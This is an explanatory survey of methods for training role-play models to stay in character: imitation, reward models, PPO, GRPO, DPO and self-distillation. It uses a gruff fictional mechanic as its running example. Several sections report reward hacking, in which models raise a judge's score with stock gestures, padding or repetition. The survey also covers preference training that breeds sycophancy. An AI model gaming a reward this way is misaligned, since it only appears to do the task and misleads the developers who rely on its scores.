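# Reinforcement learning and preference optimization for character fidelity in role-play models

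## Role-play models and the ways they are trained

A role-play model is a language model that speaks as a character described in a written profile. It is usually built on an ordinary chatbot model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and has already been trained by its developers to follow instructions politely. The profile goes into the prompt ahead of the conversation, and from then on the model should answer as that character would. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term general-purpose role-playing agent for a single model that can play any character from a description supplied when the conversation starts.

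A profile alone often fails to keep a model in character, so developers train these models further. Some train the model to imitate character dialogue. Others show it pairs of better and worse replies, or have it write its own replies and reward the good ones. The last two methods depend on judging which reply is better, and in ordinary chatbot training that judgement tends to favour polite, accommodating answers. There is disagreement about whether the same tendency returns when the stated aim is fidelity to a character who is rude, stubborn or hostile.

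### Profiles and uses

Xu and colleagues describe a profile as plain text covering the character's identity and appearance, psychology, abilities, speaking style, social setting and personal history. One of their sample characters, Dr. Selene Orrick, is a 34-year-old geologist of alien worlds with a scar across her nose, who talks with "clipped precision" and prefers understanding systems to personal sentiment. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a stricter scheme after inspecting 50 popular profiles that users had written for the chat program Risu AI. It has 28 fields under five headings: personal attributes, personality traits, interpersonal relationships, motivations and abilities. Their profiles average roughly 550 to 620 words and contain about 135 to 160 separate facts. Most of those facts have no bearing on any one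 reply. Eye colour hardly ever matters, for example, although how a character treats people shows in nearly every line she speaks.

Role-play models are most obviously used for fiction. *ArcANE* (2026), a benchmark for these models, lists interactive stories, game characters, emotional companions and personalised assistants as uses. The models can also stand in for real people. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulate therapy patients, students and chat partners, which developers can use to train or test another system without involving real people. *CustomerSim* (2026) simulates retail customers, and notes that most reinforcement-learning work on keeping a persona has dealt with game and fictional characters.

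An over-pleasant character does more harm in simulation than in fiction, where it spoils a scene. Abdulhai and colleagues cite the case of a simulated patient with depression who turns cheerful after a single exchange. A counselling system trained with such patients would learn that one kind sentence is enough to relieve depression.

### The ship's mechanic

A role-play model might be given the profile of a retired ship's mechanic. She worked in the engine rooms of cargo ships for forty years, has a bad shoulder and lives alone in a flat near the docks. She speaks in short sentences and distrusts advice, especially from people who have never held a spanner. She dislikes praise because, in her experience, people who praise her want something.

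A user kindly tells her that she has looked after other people's engines all her life, deserves some care herself, and might let a doctor see her shoulder. One candidate reply is curt: "Shoulder's fine. Forty years I've had people telling me what needs fixing. Most of them couldn't find the bilge pump." The other is softened: "Thank you, that means a lot to me. You're right, I've put it off too long. I'll ring the doctor tomorrow."

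Both replies are fluent and on topic, but only the curt one fits the mechanic's character. Someone who had half forgotten the profile and was asked simply which reply is better could still reasonably pick the softened one, because it is warmer, takes up the suggestion, and ends with a woman getting her shoulder looked at.

### Fidelity, consistency, agreeableness, sycophancy

Character fidelity is how well a reply matches the character's profile in traits, values, knowledge and manner of speech, whether or not the reply is pleasant. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) describes assessment frameworks that measure similar qualities, including role knowledge, personality fidelity and value alignment.

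Persona consistency is narrower, requiring only that replies contradict neither the profile nor one another. Abdulhai and colleagues use a "prompt-to-line" score to compare each reply with the profile and a "line-to-line" score to compare it with earlier replies. They also test whether questions about the character get the same answers from the conversation as from the profile. A reply can pass the line-to-line check and still portray the character poorly. If the mechanic were grateful throughout, for example, none of her lines would contradict another. The reply "Could be. Weather's turning" would not contradict her profile either, but many other characters could have said it.

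Agreeableness is the tendency to accommodate, reassure and avoid conflict. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the other speaker at the expense of truth or of one's own stated view. If the mechanic thanked the user warmly and then declined to see a doctor, she would be agreeable and out of character, but not sycophantic. If she said "You're right, I've put it off too long," she would be closer to sycophancy, because she would be giving up her own view to please the user.

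Agreement is not a fault in itself. A meek clerk whose profile has him giving way to everyone is faithful when he does so, as is a court flatterer when he flatters. The proud mechanic who agrees is unfaithful, and so would be a meek clerk whom training had made gruff. An evaluator therefore learns little about fidelity from how often a model agrees unless they compare that count with the behavior each profile describes.

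The assistant default is the helpful, polite manner that an instruction-tuned model returns to when nothing keeps it in character. *ArcANE* describes a widely reported failure in which models gradually lose the persona and become generic, even with the profile still in context. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a small model without role-play training continued Dr. Orrick's scene by having her lead the way and tell the others to stay close, which would have suited any cautious expedition leader. Being generic and being agreeable are different failings, but either would make the mechanic considerate.

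### Imitation: supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example replies. A developer collects lines of character dialogue, the curt reply among them, and adjusts the model until each line becomes more likely in its context. Write *x* for the prompt (profile and conversation so far), *y* for the example reply and π_θ for the model with its adjustable parameters θ. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is then

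$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big]$$

which is the form that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give, with the reply's probability written out token by token. In words, it is the negative log-probability of the example reply, averaged over the examples. If the model gives the opening word "Shoulder's" a probability of 0.02, that word adds about 3.9 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it adds about 0.7.

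The softened reply does not appear in this formula. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to one. In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) criticise supervised training for encouraging lines that fit the persona but never punishing lines that contradict it. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising the loss amounts to matching the whole distribution of example replies, so if the mechanic is grateful in one example out of ten, the model will learn to be grateful about one time in ten.

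### Preference data and reward models

Preference data are replies to the same prompt that people or models have compared in pairs or ranked from better to worse. A labeller who had the mechanic's profile in mind would prefer the curt reply to the softened one. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT trains a model to imitate one specific reply token by token, while preference training compares whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid.

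A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give a reply a score. Training needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If *r* is the score, the probability that a labeller prefers the reply *y_w* to the reply *y_l* is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this expression over all the pairs. Only the gap between scores matters. If the curt reply stands one point above the softened one, the formula predicts that labellers will prefer it 73% of the time; with a gap of three points, 95%.

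Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each reply's worth plus a random error. Random errors average out over many labels, but a taste that most labellers share does not, and nothing in the formula separates it from the reply's worth. In the mechanic's case, if six in ten labellers forget the profile and choose the softened reply, the best-fitting scores place it about 0.4 above the curt one. A developer who takes that number as a measure of fidelity will be mistaken.

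*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to role-play. Each benchmark item contains two conversations with the same profile and history that differ only in the last message. A reward model passes the item if it gives the higher score to the reply annotators chose.

The reward model can be replaced by a judge, a general language model prompted with a rubric to score or compare replies. The judge has had no preference training for this task. Xu and colleagues use one that writes an analysis under each heading of the rubric, including character consistency, and then derives a score. Judges are easy to set up and re-instruct, but they have usually been through preference training themselves.

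### Reinforcement learning: PPO and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward model or judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate at each point in a reply what score to expect. Training then makes the reply's tokens more probable where it does better than expected and less probable where it does worse. PPO also limits the size of each update so that a single batch with unusually high scores doesn't change the model too much. Abdulhai and colleagues train their simulated patients and students this way, using a judge's consistency scores as the reward.

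GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the critic and scores each reply against others sampled for the same prompt. If the model writes eight answers to the user's advice, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of the answers are grateful and one is grudging: "I'll think about it. Don't fuss." If the judge rewards fidelity, training strongly reinforces the grudging answer, even though it is still far from the curt reply. A judge that favors warmth would instead make it the most strongly discouraged of the eight. Because answers are compared only within the group, eight grateful answers with identical scores would teach the model nothing.

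Both algorithms usually include a penalty for straying from a reference model, often the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty helps prevent collapse into nonsense, but it also preserves some of the reference model's manners. The solution that Zeng and colleagues derive quantifies this effect. If the reference model finds the softened reply twenty times as probable as the curt one, then even after perfect training the curt reply becomes more probable only if its reward is higher by more than about three times the weight of the penalty. Even a reward that correctly favors the curt reply may therefore be too small to overcome the reference model's tendency toward politeness.

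The other persistent risk is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving at what the score was meant to measure. Xu and colleagues saw rewards rise while their models kept producing stock gestures and phrases that could fit many characters. A model playing the mechanic might similarly learn to get high scores from the judge by including a grunt and an oily rag in every reply, regardless of what she then agrees to.

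### Learning from pairs directly: DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without using a separate reward model or sampling new replies. Given the mechanic's pair, it raises the probability of the curt reply relative to the softened one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before training.

The choice of rejected reply then determines what the model learns to avoid. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of counselling models, varies the rejected reply to train against giving in to the client, confronting the client, or both. For the mechanic, rejecting the softened reply in favour of the curt one trains the model not to express gratitude. Rejecting a burst of foul-mouthed abuse instead trains the model not to be abusive, without directly teaching it anything about gratitude. A developer who worries mainly about offensive output could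 fill a data set with the second kind of pair and end up with a milder mechanic than the profile describes.

The label also doesn't have to come from anyone's preference. *ACTOR* (2026), a method for characters from literature, uses what the character does in the book as the preferred item and an action of similar length and format that does not fit the character as the rejected one. For example, if the character slams the door in the book, that is the preferred action, regardless of what an annotator would choose.

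### Early history

Rewards for staying in persona predate today's role-play models, and the early work, from 2019 to 2023, aimed only at persona consistency. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) based its reward on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Its personas came from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers who each played a part described in four or five sentences. A classifier compared each generated reply with those sentences, rewarding entailment and penalizing contradiction. The share of replies that contradicted the persona fell to 5.56%, compared with 9.00% for the best earlier system. This result also depended on a second reward for sounding natural. With the consistency reward alone, contradictions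 still fell, but replies became clearly less fluent and varied. Shea and Yu later trained Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 on existing lines instead of replies sampled during training. They labelled about 42,000 lines +1 if they matched a persona or −1 if they contradicted it. In tests with 30 people per system, one variant raised the consistency rating from 3.67 to 4.30 out of 5, but conversation quality fell from 3.20 to 2.77, and several testers complained that the bot ignored what they had said and talked about its persona. A gentler variant improved both ratings, to 3.97 and 3.33. These studies show that rewarding persona consistency too strongly can make conversation worse. They could show little about agreeableness, because the sample personas are mostly facts and tastes, such as owning a cat called Tom or liking to run, which a friendly reply doesn't contradict.

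### Where pleasantness could enter

The problem changes with a character like the mechanic, for whom pleasantness is itself an error. The reward is meant to measure fidelity, but the people or models who assign it may also favour pleasant replies, and their habits or training give some reason to expect this. Zeng and colleagues illustrate preference data with a student who must write to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer apologises courteously, and the rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. That label is sensible for an assistant, but the rejected answer would suit the mechanic. Lambert likewise compares a blunt reply to a panicking speaker with a supportive one, and credits preference training with the "warm, and engaging" answers that people now expect. Abdulhai and colleagues remark that the cheerfulness such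 training produces can conflict with simulating people who are depressed or disagreeable.

Labels made for role-play may also have this problem. For their benchmark, Ding and colleagues had annotators apply seven role-play criteria, including engaging the user through expressive language, and five general standards, including helpfulness. They kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better on at least one count and no worse on the others. Read strictly, that rule discards the mechanic's pair if an annotator finds her curt reply less helpful than the softened one. The annotators who ranked replies for the training data were told to mark down "emotional flatness", which a hurried reader could easily see in the mechanic's curt replies.

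However, the same instructions told those annotators to prioritise fidelity to the character's settings, and people can follow such an instruction. An experienced reader of fiction does not mark a villain down for being evil. The worry is a conjecture about how labellers and judges behave when the two standards conflict, and it needs evidence from characters for whom they do conflict.

Such evidence is hard to collect, because a judge biased toward warmth would report rising fidelity even as the mechanic became softer. To avoid this kind of problem, Song and colleagues evaluated their system with a different classifier from the one that had rewarded it. Abdulhai and colleagues report their results on the prompt-to-line score, which can also serve as the reward in training.

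## The case for imitating character dialogue

Once a developer adds a novelist's dialogue to the data set, SFT can train on a reply as curt as the mechanic's without anyone judging whether it is better than the softened one. Labellers and judges may prefer warmth, but SFT does not train on their scores. Novels, plays and film scripts are full of people who snap, sulk, lie, change the subject or refuse to answer, and a model that learns to match their dialogue learns those replies along with the kind ones.

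Given enough scenes, imitation also teaches a model when a character departs from her usual manner and how often. A good novelist might make a gruff mechanic short with a stranger who offers advice but patient with a trainee who asks about a fuel pump. A rubric that simply rewarded gruffness would favor a gruff reply to the trainee too.

However, the quality of SFT is limited by its examples. A model trained on polite conversation will be polite, and *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on warm, empathetic dialogue made models more sycophantic. The case for imitation therefore depends on human-written dialogue for characters of every temperament.

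### From novels to training data

Character dialogue is readily available. *OdysSim* (2026), a project on simulating human behaviour, lists data sets of film dialogue and conversations from the television series *Friends*, as well as CoSER, a collection built specifically for role-play.

To make that collection, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, started with the top 1,000 titles on Goodreads's "Best Books Ever" list and obtained the text of 771. These include *Wuthering Heights*, *Crime and Punishment* and *A Clockwork Orange*, so the collection has many disagreeable characters. It contains 17,966 characters and 29,798 conversations of about 13 utterances each.

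Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the extraction for CoSER. The pipeline cuts each book into chunks, mostly at chapter breaks, and carries any interrupted scene over to the next chunk. Claude then summarises the plot, copies out the dialogue, and describes the setting and each speaker's motivation. In a later pass it merges different names for the same person, and it writes each character's profile from their collected scenes. The spoken words always come from the book. Actions and private thoughts may also come from the book, but Claude sometimes infers them from context.

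In each training example, the model plays one character in one conversation. The prompt contains the scene and the character's profile, and the other characters' lines serve as input. Only the chosen character's messages count towards the loss. Minor characters get examples too, even when the prompt contains little beyond the scene.

CoSER tests the imitation of book dialogue in combination with assistant training, which works against it. Wang and colleagues started with Meta's LLaMA 3.1 Instruct models, which had already been trained as assistants, and half of the tokens they added were general assistant data, included to preserve the models' other abilities. They also removed messages in a safety check, but only 602 of some 392,000.

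### What book dialogue changed

In the CoSER test, a model plays every character in a scene that it did not see in training. GPT-4o then compares the result with the original conversation and deducts points for flaws. Training on CoSER raised the character-fidelity score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 40.2 to 46.9 out of 100, and that of the 70-billion-parameter model from 43.7 to 48.8. The larger model evidently learned more than the lines of particular books, because it still led on books that were entirely absent from training, averaging 60.8 across four scores, against 56.9 for the LLaMA model it started from.

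Human readers rated the larger CoSER model more favorably than GPT-4o did. Three annotators scored 20 scenes each on a ten-point scale, and gave the CoSER model 6.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.2 and GPT-4o 5.0. When GPT-4o was the judge, it had scored itself slightly higher than the CoSER model.

One of the case studies involves Cersei Lannister, the proud and hostile queen in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. In the original scene, she suppresses her anger. The larger CoSER model reproduced this, whereas the assistant models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave her a stock arrogance that exaggerated her unpleasantness. This is a failure of fidelity, as making her nice would be, but a simple count of agreeable replies would not detect it.

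The characters' evasiveness also carried over to the models. When Wang and colleagues gave their models a personality interview, the CoSER models tended to reply too briefly or decline to answer, so the researchers had to add an instruction to answer honestly and in detail. This evasiveness makes interviews harder, but the mechanic would respond the same way to most questions about herself.

However, models can still fall back on their default assistant style after this training. *ACTOR*, which reuses CoSER's scenes, includes an exchange about the model of a dome. The smaller CoSER model produces a sensible question about the dome's shape, and the conversation soon turns to general reassurance. This is one selected case, but critics of role-play models would expect this kind of drift.

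### Dialogue written by models

Because collecting human dialogue takes work, many developers have a strong assistant model write the characters' lines instead. SFT copies those lines as closely as it would human ones, including the assistant model's mannerisms. Wang and colleagues point to Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a role-play model tuned on synthetic dialogue, which scored 42.4 for character fidelity, below the 43.7 of LLaMA 3.1 without role-play training. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Higgs is built on an earlier version of LLaMA.

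*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares people and models playing the same hostile parts. In an existing data set, teenagers had role-played bullies, victims and their supporters in four scenarios, including one in which a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet performance. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and xAI's Grok-2 wrote conversations for the same scenarios. The prompt asked for realistic aggression, and the researchers sent it again whenever a model refused.

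Three annotators then read excerpts without knowing who had written them. They recognised bullying in every excerpt from the teenagers, Llama and Grok, but in only 66.7% of GPT-4o's. Apologies and defensive statements made up 71% of messages from the victim's supporters in GPT-4o's conversations, compared with 25% in the teenagers'. Grok's bullies erred in the other direction, swearing more than four times as often as the teenage ones. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only ten teenage conversations and forty from each model. But the differences between models are large, and a role-play model trained on GPT-4o's bullies would learn to portray hostility differently from one trained on Grok's.

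Letting two models talk to each other creates further problems. *SPASM* (2026) describes personas drifting and speakers echoing one another in such conversations, and suggests alignment training as one of three possible causes. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) reports that model-written talk between children and adults was too wordy, too grammatical and too closely matched between speakers. In its pilot study, a 4-billion-parameter model moderately fine-tuned on real transcripts came much closer to the sentence patterns of natural speech than a far larger model that was only prompted, which supports the case for human data.

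*Operation Veja* (2026), a position paper on role-play training, argues that synthetic data limit how good a role-play model can become. Its example is a character who wants to share what she knows but also to seem professional and guarded. The paper argues that a model such as GPT-4 cannot balance the two, so it writes her as either too mean or too open, and any model trained on that dialogue inherits the fault. Newer models may write her better, but a model trained on their dialogue would still depend on how well they write.

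Some developers mix human-written and synthetic conversations. *Echo-N1* (2025) added human-written conversations to its companion model's synthetic data because the synthetic ones missed some human nuance. Editors then corrected typing errors and removed verbal tics from the human-written conversations. A similar clean-up of the mechanic's lines could easily remove some of her voice.

### Imitation against a judge's score

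In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared imitation with training on a judge's score. They used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, and DailyDialog, a dataset with 11,118 training conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk. They cut each conversation after every turn, which gave them 76,052 examples where the task is to produce the next turn.

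The four conditions tested two rewards, each with and without written reasoning before the reply. The first reward was a score from a judge, another copy of the same Qwen model. The judge compared each reply with the true one and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for keeping all the information. GRPO trained the model on this score, with 16 sampled replies per prompt. The second reward was the log-probability of the true reply, which training raised directly. Without reasoning, this is ordinary SFT.

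| Training | Reasons first | Mean log-probability of the true reply | Win rate against the true reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | No | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's score | No | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge's score | Yes | −10.2 | No wins |
| Log-probability, reasoning as a latent variable | Yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these log-probabilities are averages per token, as is usual, SFT raised the typical probability of a token in the true reply from about 3% to 18%. Judge training lowered it to about 1%, or to less than 0.01% when the model reasoned first.

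SFT optimises log-probability, so it was bound to do well on that measure. The win rates are a more independent check. For each conversation, two annotators were shown the model's reply and the real one, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the more appropriate. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about half the time, and SFT's win rate was close to that.

The judge's scores, meanwhile, kept rising, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The models had learned to raise their scores with replies that didn't read like real conversation. One produced a long, repetitive monologue full of side issues. Another was excessively polite and repeated affirmations. Gandhi and colleagues also found models repeating recent lines word for word, asking needless questions and offering several alternative replies in parentheses. When they filtered out the simpler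 tricks and added a reward based on length, the models developed new ones.

A reward can make a model agreeable again even when nobody has preferred agreeable replies. Neither part of this reward scored politeness. Agreeableness probably returned because a longer reply has more chances to include what the true reply contained, and an assistant model pads its replies with courtesies. If the true reply is the mechanic's remark about her shoulder, her forty years and the bilge pump, a candidate that included all three, then thanked the user and promised to ring the doctor, would get full marks for information and lose marks only for meaning.

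### Reasoning as a latent variable

Reasoning made judge training worse but helped when the target was the true reply. The method behind the improvement treats the model's reasoning as a latent variable, a step that affects the outcome but does not appear in the data. DailyDialog, for example, contains what people said but not what they were thinking.

Write *x* for the conversation so far, *y* for the true reply and *z* for a thought that the model writes before replying. The probability that the model gives the true reply is an average over all the thoughts it might have had, each weighted by its own probability:

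$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to generate the thought "she's too proud for this" or "she's touched". The curt reply has a probability of 0.2 after the first thought and 0.002 after the second, so its average probability is 0.101.

Ideally, training would raise the logarithm of this average. There are far too many possible thoughts to add up, though, and optimising the expression directly from a few samples is unstable. Gandhi and colleagues instead use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

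$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

In the example, the left side is −2.29 and the right side is −3.91. The right side is a lower bound on the left side, which is the quantity that matters, and training raises that bound.

The parameters θ affect the floor in two ways, through the thoughts the model tends to have and through the reply it gives after each thought. Differentiating with the product rule produces one term for each. The identity ∇p = p∇log p then turns the term for thoughts into an average that sampling can estimate:

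$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is SFT on the true reply, with the thought added to the prompt. The second is reinforcement learning on the thought, with the log-probability of the true reply as the reward. The baseline *b* reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. In practice the method compares 16 thoughts sampled for the same conversation, as GRPO does with replies. With only the two thoughts in the example, the baseline would be −3.91. The proud thought would become more probable because it scores 2.3 above the baseline, and the touched thought would become less probable because it scores 2.3 below.

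This method uses reinforcement learning without a judge. The model can reason in any way, however uncharitable, and training reinforces the reasoning that best predicts what the person said.

### How far the experiment reaches

DailyDialog has no character profiles. It consists of ordinary, mostly civil conversation, so warmth is often the right prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker's cat has run away. The latent-variable model responds with sympathy, while the SFT model responds with a question the speaker has already answered. The experiment shows that imitation can reproduce the way people talk in the training data. It is reasonable to expect the same for a hostile character, but this study did not test that.

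The judge was also weak, with 3 billion parameters, and it measured a reply's resemblance to a single reference reply rather than its fit with a profile. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training. But on 50 samples that people had rated, even Claude Opus 4.5's scores for the speaker's intention and style correlated with the human ratings at only 0.34 and 0.35. Gandhi and colleagues therefore left both criteria out of the reward, although a judge of character would need them most.

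With two annotators and 100 samples per model, a win rate could easily be off by several points. Chance may therefore explain the 2.5-point gap between SFT and the latent-variable method, but it doesn't explain why the judge-trained models failed to win a single comparison.

### Surface style

Critics of SFT object that it teaches a model to sound like a character but not to respond as the character would. A model might pick up the mechanic's clipped sentences and engine-room vocabulary, yet agree to see the doctor when she would refuse.

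*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) partly supports this objection. Its researchers fine-tuned two small models on social media posts and dialogues labelled by personality, and had three language-model judges assess the results. The tuned models were no better at playing different personalities than the original models with instructions alone, although the tuned Qwen models used more varied language. The paper calls for better training data that are closer to the task, and a personality label on a social media post is indeed a poor guide to how its writer would answer unwanted advice. Gandhi and colleagues' SFT model was similarly fluent but unconvincing when it played the mother of a sick child. It told the child, "Maybe you should go to the doctor," though few mothers would send a child alone. The latent-variable model had her offer to call the doctor and stay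 at home.

Plain examples of dialogue may lack the characters' reasons for what they say. When Wang and colleagues trained their larger model without the characters' inner thoughts, its average score fell from 59.1 to 56.0.

Imitation can teach a model dispositions as well as style. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned assistant models on short synthetic stories, including a set in which helpful characters become harmful after someone insults them. The assistant then also became harmful when insulted, although the training used no reward and only asked it to write stories. It had learned both the disposition and the circumstances that trigger it. This is encouraging for role-play developers because it suggests that imitation can teach a character's temper, but it is also a problem because they want that temper to appear only in the character's own scenes.

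### Learning from its own mistakes

A second objection is that one slip can lead to more. During SFT, every earlier line in the conversation is the author's, but in use the model has to continue from its own lines. If it once lets the mechanic say "Thank you, that means a lot", that line becomes part of the next prompt and makes further gratitude more likely. The training data have no scenes in which she recovers from being out of character. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and in theory the resulting errors can grow with the square of the conversation's length.

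Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, propose a remedy that still needs no reward model. In their method, on-policy self-distillation, one model serves as both student and teacher. The student is given a summary of the character of about 100 tokens and writes its own side of a long conversation. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, gets a full profile of about 2,000 tokens. At each position in the student's reply, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Training therefore corrects the student on the conversations it actually produces, including those in which it has already slipped out of character.

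The correction depends on the teacher's confidence. Where the full profile largely determines what the character would say, as with a catchphrase or a moral judgement, the loss pushes the student to copy the teacher's few likely choices. Elsewhere, as in a greeting, it encourages the student to keep the teacher's whole range. Antagonists had the largest share of positions where the teacher was confident, at 43.5%, so a detailed profile seems to give especially firm guidance for them. However, the teacher can be confident and wrong. It is still an assistant model, and if it softens the mechanic even when given her full profile, the student will learn the softened version.

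The method still uses ordinary imitation, through an SFT term on real character dialogue, mostly from CoSER. Without this term, fluency fell from 91.7 to 72.4 out of 100. A GPT-5.1 judge also discards student conversations that are badly out of character. This filter makes training depend on a judge's preferences again, but only slightly, since removing it lowered the main benchmark score by 0.04.

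The method scored 3.51 on that benchmark, which runs from 1 to 5, compared with 3.00 for SFT, 3.15 for SFT followed by DPO, and 3.39 for a version of Abdulhai and colleagues' reinforcement learning. The difference was clearest in long conversations. Between 10 and 60 turns, consistency with the profile fell from 88.2 to 83.0 with self-distillation, from 86.0 to 74.0 with reinforcement learning, and from 82.0 to 60.0 with SFT. When a user asked Sherlock Holmes at turn 15 whether he ever felt lonely, the SFT model said that he sometimes did and that this was natural for anyone. The self-distilled Holmes deflected the question and admitted only to "a certain... restlessness" between cases. Human annotators preferred the self-distilled replies to SFT's in 62.8% of comparisons and SFT's in 18.8%.

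Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained from only one random starting point for each main comparison, so the gap of 0.12 over reinforcement learning is uncertain. A bigger limitation is that all these scores come from models that saw only the brief summary, which is the condition that self-distillation trains for. With the full profile in the prompt, reinforcement learning scored 4.35, SFT 4.23 and self-distillation 4.08. Those scores don't support replacing SFT with self-distillation when a developer can give the model the mechanic's whole profile. The 60-turn results do suggest that SFT models portray a character less faithfully as a conversation gets longer, but those results also come from the brief summary.

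## The case for rewarding consistency with reinforcement learning

SFT gives a model no practice at recovering from its own slips. In reinforcement learning, the model writes both the slip and what follows it, and a reward for staying in character applies to both. The reward can also directly make default assistant behavior, such as a grateful reply, less probable. SFT does this only indirectly.

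Abdulhai and colleagues argue for using reinforcement learning to reward consistency in models that simulate people. They call the model that plays the person a user simulator and the model that talks to it, for example as a therapist or teacher, a task agent. Developers usually hold the simulator fixed and train the task agent, but Abdulhai and colleagues do the reverse.

### The patient who recovers too soon

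One of their sample patients is Alex, a 34-year-old IT technician with severe imposter syndrome. Alex attributes every success to luck and deflects compliments, much as the mechanic does. The therapist is another language model, instructed to be warm and to push gently past surface-level answers.

In this situation, an ordinary model playing the patient tends to act cured within a few turns. When the therapist offers comfort, the model accepts it graciously and moves towards a solution. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to the cheerfulness that preference training produces.

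Larger models do not solve the problem. When Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played a partner in friendly conversation, the judge found that 97% of its lines fitted the profile. When it played a patient, the figure was 64%, about the same as for the 8-billion-parameter version. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 99% and 46%. The sample was 30 conversations, but the gaps are wide. The personas for friendly conversation include an optimistic social-work student and a calm, empathetic sustainability coordinator, so an assistant hardly has to change its manner to play them.

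### Three measures of consistency

To turn consistency into a reward, Abdulhai and colleagues use a judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Write *J(a, b)* for its verdict on whether two pieces of text are consistent, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let *P* be the profile and *y₁* to *y_T* the simulator's lines in one conversation. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the profile:

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, y_t)$$

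Line-to-line consistency compares each line with all the speaker's earlier ones. The minimum in the formula means that a single conflict is enough to give a line zero:

$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\, \min_{i<t} J(y_i, y_t)$$

Question-and-answer consistency uses *K* questions about the profile. After each turn, it compares the simulator's current answer to a question, *â*, with the answer *a* that the profile gives:

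$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Suppose the mechanic speaks five times about her shoulder, and is curt in every line except the third, where she gratefully agrees to see a doctor. Her prompt-to-line score is 0.8. Her line-to-line score is 0.25, because the third line conflicts with the first two, and the fourth and fifth conflict with the third. If she had stayed grateful, her line-to-line score would have been the same, because the fourth and fifth lines would have conflicted with the first two. Line-to-line consistency therefore gives no extra reward for returning to character after a slip, but prompt-to-line consistency does.

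The two scores can differ widely. Google's small Gemma 2 model, playing patients, scored 0.98 on line-to-line consistency but 0.67 on prompt-to-line consistency. As conversations grew longer, two other models' line-to-line scores rose while their prompt-to-line scores fell. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that have drifted from the profile tend to agree with one another.

The question-and-answer measure is more lenient in practice than its formula suggests. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions for each profile, and the simulator is given the profile again when it answers them. A model that has just played a depressed patient as cheerful can still answer correctly by looking up the depression in the profile.

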